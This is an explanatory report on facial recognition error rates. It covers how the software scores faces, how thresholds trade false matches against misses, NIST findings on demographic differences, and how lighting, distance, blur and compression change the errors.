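# Facial recognition accuracy across demographic groups and image conditions, and its disclosure before deployment

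## How facial recognition matches faces and the errors it makes

Facial recognition software compares images of faces and scores how alike they are. Phone makers use it to unlock handsets, border agencies to check passports, and shops and police forces to pick out people they are looking for. Its error rates differ with ethnicity, sex and age, and rise when an image is dark, blurred, or taken from a distance or a bad angle. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses a system, has to judge whether those errors are tolerable, and relies on whatever the developer, the company or body that built the software, has measured and published.

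### From an image to a score

Suppose police want to identify a man in a frame from a street camera. This frame is called the probe image. The software compares his face with a reference database of face images, such as photographs from earlier arrests.

A detector first locates the face and marks a few landmarks on it, typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Alignment then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that those landmarks land in standard positions. A neural network turns the aligned face into a list of numbers, called a template or an embedding. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), an abolitionist critique of facial recognition, describes one current design in which the frame has about 2 million pixel values, the detector marks five landmarks, the aligned face has 12,544 pixels (112 by 112) and the template has 512 numbers.

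The recognition network never receives a face that the detector misses, and it receives a distorted image when a face is badly aligned. *CipherFace* (2025), a proposal for running facial recognition on encrypted data, cites research attributing up to 42% of overall performance to detection and another 6% to alignment, though these shares must depend heavily on the images.

The developer trains the network on photographs labelled by identity, adjusting it until it produces similar lists of numbers for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for different people. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the network as a generic extractor of identity information that, in operation, mostly processes faces that were not in its training data. How well it distinguishes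 two such faces therefore depends on what it learned from other people's.

To compare two faces, the software compares their lists. A common measure is cosine similarity:

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity compares two faces by multiplying the lists of numbers that represent them entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the magnitude of each list. The resulting similarity score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the faces belong to one person. Developers also choose their own scales. In the UK, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives results for one police system at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, while its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) uses thresholds of 2,000 to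 8,000.

The threshold is the score above which the system reports a match. A search returns every stored face above the threshold as a list of candidates ranked by score. Some deployers use no threshold and have the software return a fixed number of the closest faces, however poor the resemblance.

### One face, many faces, or no identity at all

Verification and identification both work by comparing two images. Verification (1:1) compares one face with one claimed identity, as when software checks a traveller against their passport photograph. Identification (1:N) compares one face with many stored faces, without a claimed identity.

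Software that guesses sex or age takes a single image and outputs a category or a number, without comparing the face with any other. Public debate has often confused it with facial recognition. Grother and colleagues point to two well-known MIT studies that were widely cited as evidence against facial recognition but had found poor accuracy on Black women in software that classifies gender. NIST split its testing programme in 2023 into one track for recognition and another for analysis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), which adds that sellers sometimes market analysis tools as facial recognition. A deployer cannot use a figure for age estimation to judge how often a system will produce false matches.

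### Four error rates from 1,000 comparisons

Suppose a tester runs 100 searches against a reference database of ten people, with one image each, for a total of 1,000 comparisons. In 50 of the searches, called mated searches, the person in the probe image is in the database. In the other 50, called non-mated searches, the person is absent. So 50 comparisons pair two images of the same person, and 950 pair images of different people.

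At the tester's chosen threshold, the system fails to match 3 of the 50 true pairs and wrongly matches 19 of the 950 false pairs. Ten of those 19 false matches occur in nine non-mated searches, one of which returns two wrong people.

| Rate | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Comparisons of two different people that the system calls a match | 19 of 950, or 2% |
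| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Comparisons of one person's images that the system fails to match | 3 of 50, or 6% |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Non-mated searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold | 9 of 50, or 18% |
| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | Mated searches that return the right person | 47 of 50, or 94% |

The same software at the same threshold thus has a false match rate of 2% and a false positive identification rate of 18%. Each non-mated search gave it ten chances to go wrong. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out the relation for a database of N faces:

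FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a match. When the false match rate (FMR) is very small, the FPIR is roughly N times the FMR, where N is the number of faces in the database. At an FMR of one in a million, about one in six of these searches would return a match from a database of 180,000 faces. Nearly all of them would return a match from the Police National Database, which holds 16.5 million records according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. NIST cautions that a significant minority of identification algorithms do not make N separate comparisons, and that some of these keep the FPIR steady as the database grows. The formula does not apply to this minority, so their FPIR can only be measured through trial searches.

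"Accuracy" on its own could mean any of the four rates or none of them. Software that never reported a match would have a perfect FMR. Grother and colleagues observe that a fall in TPIR from 98.5% to 97% looks slight but doubles the number of misses. TPIR also depends on the length of the candidate list, since a correct match in fortieth place helps only if somebody looks at forty faces. The FPIR excludes the nine false matches in the example's mated searches, although each of those also put forward a wrong person.

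Without a threshold, every search for a person who is not in the database returns candidates, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100%. Avoiding a false match then depends entirely on the person who reviews the list.

### What the threshold trades away

On a plot of comparison scores, the scores for pairs of different people form a hump at the low end of the scale, and those for pairs of images of the same person form a second hump higher up. In a good system the humps are far apart, but their tails overlap because some strangers look alike and some photographs of the same person look different. The threshold is a vertical line through the overlap. Different-person scores to the right of the line are false matches, and same-person scores to the left are misses. Moving the line to the right reduces false matches but increases misses.

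An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Group A's scores for photos of different people follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and its scores for photos of the same person follow one with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Group B's scores follow the same two curves, each shifted up by 0.05.

| | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
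| Group A, FMR | 0.135% | 0.003% |
| Group B, FMR | 0.62% | 0.023% |
| Group A, FNMR | 0.62% | 4.8% |
| Group B, FNMR | 0.18% | 1.9% |

For Group A, the higher threshold produces about one-fortieth as many false matches but nearly eight times as many misses. Real systems have the same trade-off. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the software behind the UK's police database, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the true positive identification rate (TPIR) from 91.9% to 99.0% and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) from zero to 2.7%.

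At the same threshold, Group B's false match rate is between four and five times Group A's. At the stricter threshold of 0.50, it is more than seven times. A stricter threshold reduces false matches in both groups but widens the ratio between them, a pattern the National Physical Laboratory also saw in the candidates its test searches returned. Group B also has fewer misses than Group A, so the system is "less accurate" for Group B only in its false matches. In real groups, same-person and different-person scores may not rise together. If only the different-person scores rise, Group B has more false matches without having fewer misses.

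A difference in error rates between demographic groups is called a demographic differential. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) found that, on photographs of real people, one system's false match rate (FMR) was 8.7 times as high for Indian faces, the worst-affected ethnic group, as for White faces, the least affected. Seven openly available systems showed smaller ratios, from 2.8 to 3.6.

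The vast majority of systems apply one threshold to everyone, so a useful test must do the same. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, recommends using a single threshold and calculating FMR and FNMR for each group. The paper also warns that tuning a separate threshold for each group gives overly optimistic fairness results.

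Poor images also shift the distributions of match scores. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) fixed a threshold on clear, mugshot-quality photographs and then degraded the probe images. As quality fell, the share of people in the database whom the search recognised dropped below 2%, while it still correctly rejected nearly everyone who was not in the database. A deployer who checked only for false matches would have thought the system was working well. The experiment used one recognition method and photographs of Black men only, so the exact figure will not carry over to other systems. Poor images can also cause false matches, and Pangelinan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the FPIR passed 20% on such images.

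### Who bears a false match

In verification, a false non-match is mostly a nuisance to an honest user, who tries again. A false match lets an impostor through, which is a security problem for the system's owner. In identification, the harm is distributed differently, and who is harmed depends on how police use the search. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a UK government factsheet, describes three kinds of use.

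Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by against a watchlist, and an officer at the scene decides how to respond to an alert. Police in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces this way in 2024, according to POST. A false match usually affects a passer-by who is not on the watchlist and then has to satisfy an officer about their identity. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) notes that a false alert can also log someone on the watchlist as being somewhere they were not.

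In operator-initiated use, an officer photographs a person during an encounter and a phone app immediately searches for a match. A false match can lead to further questions for that person. Because the officer can retake a poor photograph, National Physical Laboratory testers expected good images from this use.

Retrospective facial recognition compares a stored image from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media with a reference database after an event. A trained operator examines the candidates and passes a likely match to an investigating officer. Police forces in England and Wales ran 252,798 such searches in 2024. A false match harms someone in the database whose face resembles the suspect's, and who may have been nowhere near the event, while the suspect may benefit. POST records that the technology was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

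In retrospective searches, then, the people at risk of a false match are those in the database. A group's share of the false matches depends on the software and, according to NIST, on how many of the group's members are in the database and how often police search for people from that group. The National Physical Laboratory found that most candidates belonged to the same demographic category as the person in the probe image. A force that mainly searches for young Black men will therefore mainly put forward other young Black men as candidates, even if the software's FMR is the same for everyone.

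Misses have victims as well. They include the person whose attacker goes unidentified and the missing child whom a camera fails to recognise.

A deployer's first step, before reading any test report, is to write down the use, the images, the reference database and the error that matters most. A shop might write "live use; ceiling cameras at the entrance, often backlit; a watchlist of 300 people; worst error, staff confronting an innocent customer". A detective unit might write "retrospective use; doorbell footage at night; several million custody photographs; worst error, arresting someone from the database who was not there". Grother and colleagues ask anyone who reports demographic effects to give much the same information, along with the threshold, the group affected and the remedy for a mistake. The shop can then see that a low FMR for verification with passport photographs is almost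 no guide to how the system will perform at its entrance.

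## Reading published tests for differences between demographic groups

Once a deployer has settled the use, the images, the database and which error would be worst, it can turn to published tests. The largest come from NIST. Developers around the world voluntarily submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on government photographs that the developers never see. Sellers and critics both quote the results, and much of their disagreement comes from quoting different numbers.

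### How NIST measures a difference

*FRTE Demographics*, a web page from NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, covers verification. To measure false matches, NIST compares good frontal portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 demographic groups. For each algorithm, NIST sets one threshold, the score that gives an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000 comparisons, and calculates each group's FMR at that threshold. This holds every algorithm to the same overall FMR, whatever scoring scale its developer uses.

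A test's FMR depends heavily on whether it compares people from the same demographic group. In a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother, who leads this work at NIST, showed one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35 (Grother, 2026). The algorithm falsely matched two Ghanaian men about once in 1,550 comparisons, but a Ghanaian man with a Polish man at most about once in a million. A test that paired strangers at random would consist largely of easy comparisons between people from different groups, and would report a reassuringly low FMR. Matched pairs also better reflect the real risk, since an impostor will borrow the passport of someone who looks like him. They are hard enough to tell apart that even an algorithm's best group can have an FMR above 0.00003.

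NIST measures misses separately from false matches, using poorer photographs. It compares a medium-quality photograph from airport immigration with a good portrait of the same person, sets the threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00001, and reports the false non-match rate (FNMR) by region of birth. Bad lighting or a badly placed camera can raise one group's misses, whereas false matches differ between groups even when every photograph is good. The two halves of the page use different photographs and thresholds, so a reader cannot combine an FMR from one with an FNMR from the other to describe a single system in use.

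NIST tests identification by running actual searches. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes searching a database of 727,975 border-crossing photographs with 858,098 visa-style photographs. The test compares eight groups, one for each combination of two sexes and four regions of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for Eastern European women is 0.002, meaning that one in 500 non-mated searches returns a false match. The other seven groups' FPIRs at the same threshold show how far each group's rate differs from 0.002.

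### Summary measures on a five-group example

Fifty error rates per algorithm are too many to compare by eye, so NIST condenses them. The table below shows how, using invented systems. Its group rows give false matches per 100,000 comparisons.

| | System P | System Q | System R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Group B | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Group C | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Group D | 8 | 20 | 8 |
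| Group E | 16 | 40 | 16 |
| Worst over best | 16 | 2 | undefined |
| Worst over arithmetic mean | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Worst over geometric mean | 4.0 | 1.7 | undefined |
| Gini coefficient | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

The worst-over-best ratio divides the highest group rate by the lowest. For System P, it is 16 / 1 = 16. The ratio is easy to understand, but it depends on only two groups, so a chance result in either one changes it.

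Worst over mean divides the highest group's rate by the average rate across all groups. System P's arithmetic mean is 31 / 5 = 6.2, which gives a ratio of 16 / 6.2 = 2.6. Its geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five rates. The product is 1,024 and its fifth root is 4, so the ratio is 16 / 4 = 4. The geometric mean suits rates that differ by multiples, because one very high rate raises it less than it raises the arithmetic mean.

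The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, takes in every pair of groups:

G = (average difference between two groups) / (2 × average rate)

System P has ten pairs of groups. Their differences add up to 72 and average 7.2, so G = 7.2 / 12.4 = 0.58. G is 0 when all groups have equal rates and 1 when a single group has all the false matches. According to NIST, ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires both the Gini coefficient and worst over geometric mean.

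System Q is the fairest by every one of these measures, yet every group has more false matches under Q than under System P. System R differs from P only in making no errors for Group A. This improvement harms no one, but it raises the Gini coefficient and makes two of the ratios impossible to calculate. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports that the testing company Fime and academic partners concluded that no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias. A deployer should therefore ask for the error rate of each group, above all the worst one, and use the summary measures only to decide which algorithms to examine more closely.

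### What NIST found in 2019

In a 2019 study, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, drawn from US police mugshots, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. False positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3.

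On the good application photographs, false positives were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China instead had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. In US mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Women had more false positives than men, though this gap was smaller than the one between ethnic groups. The oldest and youngest people had more than the middle-aged.

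Misses followed a different pattern, which depended on the type of photograph. In the mugshots, Black and White people had the fewest misses, and Asian and American Indian people had more. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had the most. A claim that facial recognition is "less accurate for Black people" can therefore be checked only if it specifies the type of error and the kind of photograph.

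### The tables of 2025 and 2026

Those algorithms are now at least seven years old. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) analysed a newer verification table, dated 5 March 2025, which was still on NIST's demographics page in June 2026. The top-performing algorithm falsely matched West African women over 65 in about one in 50 comparisons, which was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Averaged over the ten best performers, the FMR was 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35.

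*A Critical Choice* (Paravision, undated) gives NIST's figures for the 25 algorithms with the fewest misses. Paravision is a developer and chose a comparison that it wins, but the figures it gives for Recognito's algorithm, which has the fewest misses, agree with what the Federation reports about the leading algorithm. Eight of the 25 algorithms appear here.

| Algorithm | FMR in its worst group | Overall FNMR |
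|---|---|---|
| Paravision 013 | 0.086% (1 in 1,160) | 0.19% |
| Toshiba 008 | 0.44% (1 in 230) | 0.17% |
| ROC 016 | 0.83% (1 in 120) | 0.18% |
| Clearview AI 001 | 0.85% (1 in 118) | 0.19% |
| Idemia 010 | 1.45% (1 in 69) | 0.17% |
| SenseTime 008 | 1.71% (1 in 59) | 0.17% |
| Recognito 001 | 1.88% (1 in 53) | 0.13% |
| Intema 001 | 2.07% (1 in 48) | 0.15% |

All 25 algorithms miss between 0.13% and 0.19% of true matches, a spread that few deployers would notice, but their worst-group false match rates (FMRs) differ by up to a factor of 24. Recognito's algorithm has the fewest misses but the third-highest worst-group FMR. The worst group is West African women over 65 for every algorithm except Paravision's, for which it is Eastern European males aged 12 to 20.

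The gaps can be as wide in identification. In one example from NIST's December 2025 explanation, the FPIR is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. NIST holds the rate for Eastern European women at 0.002, so about two in five searches for an East Asian woman who is not in the database return someone else. In another example, the FPIR for West African women is 19 times that for Eastern European women, or roughly one search in 26. But NIST also cites an algorithm for which no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women. Grother's June 2026 talk included another case, with an FPIR of 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

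These identification figures depend on both the software and the make-up of the database, which holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. More faces from a group mean more chances of a false match within it. NIST corrects for this by dividing a group's FPIR by the number of its entries in the database, which gives an "implied FMR". Using the number of people as a rough substitute for the number of entries, the 200-fold gap for East Asian women falls to about 60-fold, and the 19-fold gap for West African women rises to about 50-fold. The same software would produce different gaps on a police database with a different mix of groups.

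Differences in misses remain much smaller than differences in false matches, according to NIST and the Federation of American Scientists, although age can matter a lot. Grother reported that a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm, searching 1.6 million border photographs, missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys when the stored picture was ten years old and showed them as young teenagers. A deployer looking for missing young people should weigh these miss rates more heavily than any gap in false matches.

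Some evidence suggests that developers can narrow the gaps. The Federation of American Scientists followed eight companies through successive submissions to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and ROC reduced their ratios for region, sex and age, SenseTime's rose, and the other four had mixed records. However, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that the leading algorithms had changed places while the disparities persisted.

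### Why an accurate algorithm can keep a large ratio

NIST's verification tables list first the algorithms that least often fail to match two photographs of the same person. A developer can improve the similarity scores for such pairs for years while the software still gives higher ones to photographs of two elderly West African women than to photographs of two Polish men.

A system can become more accurate for every group without changing the ratio between their error rates. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a system with error rates of 2% for men and 4% for women, replaced by one with rates of 1% and 2%. The absolute difference falls from two percentage points to one, but the ratio is still two. If the rates were one and two in a billion, the ratio would be the same but would not matter.

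Whether a false match rate is small enough to ignore depends on how many comparisons the system makes, which is one to unlock a phone and may be millions in a search. NIST uses an example to answer the objection that its false match rates are too small to matter. In the example, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons, two men once in 10 million, and never a woman with a man. Searching for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the database then produces about 200 false positives among the women, who make up a fifth of the database, and 8 among the men.

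The first step is to multiply the absolute error rate for the worst-affected group by the number of comparisons the deployer expects. If the result is negligible, the ratio of error rates between groups hardly matters. Otherwise, the ratio shows which groups will bear the errors, which an average over everyone would hide.

The ratio may also be useful as a warning about harder conditions. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a large ratio on good photographs may carry over to poor ones, where error rates are high for everyone, and cites some evidence that gaps widen as the task gets harder. NIST says more cautiously that poor photographs may increase or reduce the differences in false positives, depending on the algorithm, and that nobody has yet fully measured the effect. On present evidence, a large ratio in a NIST table is a reason to test the algorithm on the deployer's own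 images, but it can't be used to predict the result of that test.

### The dispute over what the tables mean

Industry groups and civil liberties campaigners drew opposite conclusions from the 2019 NIST study. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), published by the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, relies on the study's finding that some highly accurate identification algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, published by the Security Industry Association, a trade body, relies on the same finding. The association counted six suppliers of such algorithms, including suppliers to the FBI and the US border agency.

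The association also argued that large ratios often compare very small rates. In one of NIST's examples, the FMR for Black women was ten times that for White men, but was still only 0.1%. The association also questioned some of the data. One of the most accurate algorithms had an FMR of about 1% for people born in Somalia and 0.07% for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia. The association thought mislabelled photographs or different cameras were a more likely cause of this gap than differences in faces. Tony Porter, chief privacy officer of the developer Corsight AI, has since complained in *Facial recognition & NIST* that people still quote the 2019 tests although the software has advanced.

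The civil liberties campaign site Privacy SOS stressed that most algorithms in the 2019 study did worse on Black, Asian and Native American faces. More recent critics question the tests themselves. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* that NIST's photographs are too clean to represent real use. The ACLU of Missouri warns that relying on test scores alone can hide deeper problems and overstate how safe a system is.

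The word "undetectable" described only some identification algorithms, though its users suggest it applies more widely. It did not describe the best algorithms in general, or verification. NIST noted in its summary of the 2019 study that the most equitable identification algorithms were also among the most accurate. But an accurate algorithm is not necessarily equitable. In the later verification table, Recognito's algorithm had the fewest misses and one of the highest worst-group false match rates (FMRs). These rates are not always tiny, either. Twelve of the 25 algorithms in Paravision's list have an FMR above 1% in their worst group. Porter is right that nobody should judge a current product by a 2019 result, but the newer tables show the same pattern.

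The Federation of American Scientists shares some of the doubts about the data. Small groups give noisy estimates, and dividing one noisy estimate by another adds more noise. Picking the highest and lowest of 50 groups also exaggerates the gap, so the 358-fold figure is less reliable than the 23-fold average for West Africans, which draws on many groups. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading developer, told the Federation that in practice his company sees differences of about 1.5-fold between racial groups, but he gave no published data that a deployer could check.

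Mislabelling cannot explain most of the gap in the current verification table. If two photographs of one woman are labelled with different names, any good algorithm will match them, and NIST will count a false match. Such errors would therefore raise every good algorithm's false match rate by a similar amount. Paravision's algorithm had a rate below 0.09% in every group on the same test, so mislabelling can account for only a small part of the 1% to 2% rates that other algorithms have for older West African women.

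Critics rightly say that portraits and visa photographs are far easier for algorithms than a frame from a street camera. This is a serious objection for misses but a weaker one for false matches. In its reply to Canmetin and colleagues, NIST points out that the large differences in false matches appear even on good photographs. On well-controlled portraits, one algorithm in NIST's charts falsely matched Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72 comparisons and Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000.

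Demographic bias varies widely between facial recognition algorithms, so critics go too far when they treat it as uniform. Among the leading algorithms, error rates for the worst-affected group differ by a factor of 24, and a few identification algorithms come close to treating groups equally. But a deployer who picks a top-ranked product without looking further is more likely to get a large gap than a small one. By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States. The Security Industry Association had written that US police had used the technology for more than a decade without one known mistaken arrest.

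### Gender Shades and the 34% figure

The best-known number in this debate comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), one of the MIT studies of gender-guessing software that people mistake for tests of facial recognition. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by sex and skin tone. The highest error rate was 34.7%, for darker-skinned women. For lighter-skinned men, no product's error rate exceeded 0.8%.

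The software chose between only two answers, so random guessing would have been wrong half the time. It never compared one face with another, so the figure of about 34% is neither a false match rate nor a false non-match rate, and nobody can convert it into either. Campaigners therefore misread the study if they say that facial recognition "misidentifies a third of Black women". Sellers are also mistaken if they reply that *Gender Shades* was wrong, because its finding about the software it tested stands. Microsoft responded by rebalancing its training data and greatly reducing the errors.

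The study's method does apply to facial recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru reported results for darker-skinned women separately. Averages for all women and for all darker-skinned people would have hidden this group's result, which was the worst. NIST similarly combines sex, age and region to define its 50 groups. If a developer supplies only one figure for women and another for Black people, readers can't tell how accurate the system is for Black women.

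### What a ranking cannot tell a deployer

Positions near the top of NIST's list now mean little on their own. In August, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the leading algorithms' results on the established benchmarks were converging and that competition was moving to demographics and difficult images. The order also changes from one update to the next. In March, the top group was largely the same as in January apart from a strong new entry from ROC (Biometric Update, *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, 2026), but the leaders had changed again by September.

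The algorithm NIST tested may not be the one a vendor sells. NIST tests what developers submit, which can be a prototype, and does not test finished commercial products. Grother said in a talk that the benchmarks are neither a certification nor a procurement decision. The talk also featured version 020 of Paravision's software, seven versions later than the one in Paravision's published comparison. A buyer needs the exact name and version of the algorithm in the contract, and NIST's results for that version. If the product will search a database, the buyer needs NIST's identification results, since verification results may not apply.

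NIST's groups may not match the people whom the deployer will scan. NIST has no detailed records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth instead. It chooses countries with little recent migration between continents, which excludes countries such as the UK, France and the United States. "South Asia" in its tables means people born in countries such as India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, but the South Asian customers of a shop in Bradford will mostly be the British-born grandchildren of such people. The shop will also scan people of mixed heritage, who appear in none of NIST's groups. The software may be similarly accurate for these customers, but the tables contain no evidence either way.

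The deployer's threshold also differs from NIST's. A group's FMR at the setting a developer recommends or a police force prefers cannot be inferred from its FMR at an overall rate of 0.00003, and changing the threshold can change the ratio between groups as well as the rates. The shop with ceiling cameras and a watchlist of 300 people can use the tables to rule out algorithms whose worst-group rates are high even on good portraits. It cannot use them to predict how often the remaining algorithms will lead it to stop the wrong customer, because the tables are based on visa photographs and its cameras will film people walking past a backlit door.

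## Checking how lighting, distance, blur and pose change the errors

The shop's cameras point down from the ceiling at moving people with daylight behind them. Most of these conditions increase misses, some also increase false matches, and a few affect one group more than another. A deployer who knows which errors each condition causes can often correct the camera setup, which may be cheaper than replacing the software.

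The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs regular trials in which volunteers walk up to commercial cameras at a test site in Maryland. Biometric Update reported that in the 2021 trial, most errors arose when the camera took the photograph and one in four arose during matching. In the 2022 trial, the errors again came mainly from the cameras, according to Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023).

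### Exposure

A camera normally sets one exposure for the whole frame. It records brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and detail disappears at both ends. An exposure that suits a fair face can leave a dark face near the bottom of the scale, and one that suits a dark face can wash out a fair one. A bright doorway in the frame makes under-exposure worse because the camera darkens the whole picture to compensate. NIST lists under-exposed dark skin and over-exposed fair skin among the causes of misses.

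Bad exposure can also raise false matches, because faces that have lost their detail look more alike. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) measured the brightness of facial skin in 127,319 mugshots. It averaged 139 for Black men, 144 for Black women, 188 for White men and 191 for White women. The study also compared photographs of different people using two recognisers. When both photographs were strongly over-exposed, the false match rate (FMR) for White men was 73% higher than on well-exposed photographs with one recogniser and 166% higher with the other. When both were under-exposed, the FMR for Black women rose by 29% and 49%. Pairs with one dark and one bright photograph had fewer false matches but more missed matches.

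Exposure accounts for only part of the difference between groups. Wu and colleagues found that, even on well-exposed photographs, the false match rate for Black women was 34 times that for White men with an openly available recogniser, and nearly three times with a commercial one.

Fair-skinned people can also be at a disadvantage. In the same mugshot collection, two photographs of the same White woman tended to score lower than two photographs of the same Black woman, and many of the White women's photographs were over-exposed. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) selected pairs so that the difference in brightness between the two photographs was equally small for both groups, which cut the gap in scores by up to 46.8%. Selecting photographs with a better spread of light and dark across the skin cut it by up to 57.6%. Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting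 the lighting for each person, which is practical at a custody desk but not on a street.

The DHS trials also suggest that the camera matters. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) modelled the same-person scores of 148 combinations of camera and matching software. The lightness of a volunteer's face helped predict the score in 61% of combinations. Self-reported race helped in only 6%, and always alongside lightness. These products are at least five years old, so the percentages are out of date, but there is still a link between a person's skin and how the camera's sensor captures it.

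Some errors may start with how manufacturers calibrate their cameras. Vemury and Sirotin (2022), in *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design*, measured the skin of more than 1,000 volunteers and found lightness values from 23 to 66, on a scale where 0 is black and 100 is white. The relevant samples on a classic colour chart cover only 36 to 65, so tuning a camera to that chart doesn't check how it captures the darkest skin.

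### Distance, resolution and blur

Distance matters mainly because a face farther from the camera covers fewer pixels. Suppose the shop's camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide, covering six metres of the entrance. A face 15 centimetres wide then covers about 48 pixels, with about 20 between the eyes. At twice the distance, it covers about 24, with about 10 between the eyes. Enlarging the picture afterwards adds pixels but no detail.

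Low resolution and blur mainly raise misses. The collapse in recognition that Pangelinan and colleagues measured in 2026 occurred when they blurred probe images or shrank them to 18 by 18 or 14 by 14 pixels. They chose a moderate blur and the 18-pixel size to harm recognition about equally. Probe image quality affected recognition far more than the make-up of the database did.

*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) compared the effects of blur, low resolution and simulated air turbulence, which distorts faces filmed from far away. The task was to tell whether the person in the probe image was in the database. Low resolution reduced accuracy the most, and newer recognisers were affected much less than older ones.

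*Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) tested recognisers on faces reduced to 56, 28, 14 and 7 pixels. At every size, African faces had the highest false match rate (FMR), while the rate for White faces was far below the average. Training on low-resolution images can improve accuracy, but it did not consistently narrow the gap between groups.

A shorter exposure reduces motion blur when a customer is walking, but it also lets in less light, and faces with darker skin lose detail first. More light on the faces solves both problems.

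### Compression and stored photographs

Heavy compression raises misses, and how much depends on the file format. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026), who work for the developer Innovatrics, compressed face images to 1,024 or 512 bytes, small enough for a barcode on an identity document. At an FMR of one in 10,000, the software missed about 38% of true matches on a controlled set of portraits when the images were compressed to 1,024 bytes with JPEG 2000. At 512 bytes, it missed between 28% and 98% with ordinary JPEG and three newer formats, and 6% with WebP.

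JPEG 2000 also widened the gap in error rates between skin-tone groups. Hurtik and Sochor measured the gap using the equal-error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and misses are equally common. The difference between the best and worst groups grew by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points under JPEG 2000 and by at most 1.7 points under any other format. However, some groups contained only five or seven people, and the darkest-skinned group was among the easiest to recognise. The result is a good reason to avoid JPEG 2000 at very small file sizes, but it is weak evidence that compression harms darker-skinned people in particular.

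A CCTV frame is far larger than a kilobyte, although the face may occupy only a small part of it. Re-saving a compressed image is a more practical concern for investigators. Converting already compressed images from JPEG XL to HEIF added 16 to 21 points to the equal-error rate, so a detective unit should always search with the original file.

Compression has also spoiled reference images in use. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) describes a software fault that left some Police Scotland custody photographs from 2019 to 2024 below the recommended minimum size of 20 kilobytes. Further compression then made them unsuitable for facial searches of the Police National Database. A search cannot find a person whose only custody photograph is one of these, and testing the algorithm would not reveal the problem.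 About 98% of Police Scotland's 4,006 facial searches in 2023–24, which included searches of a child-abuse image database, produced no match. Police Scotland did not collect the data to show how many of those failures the faulty photographs caused.

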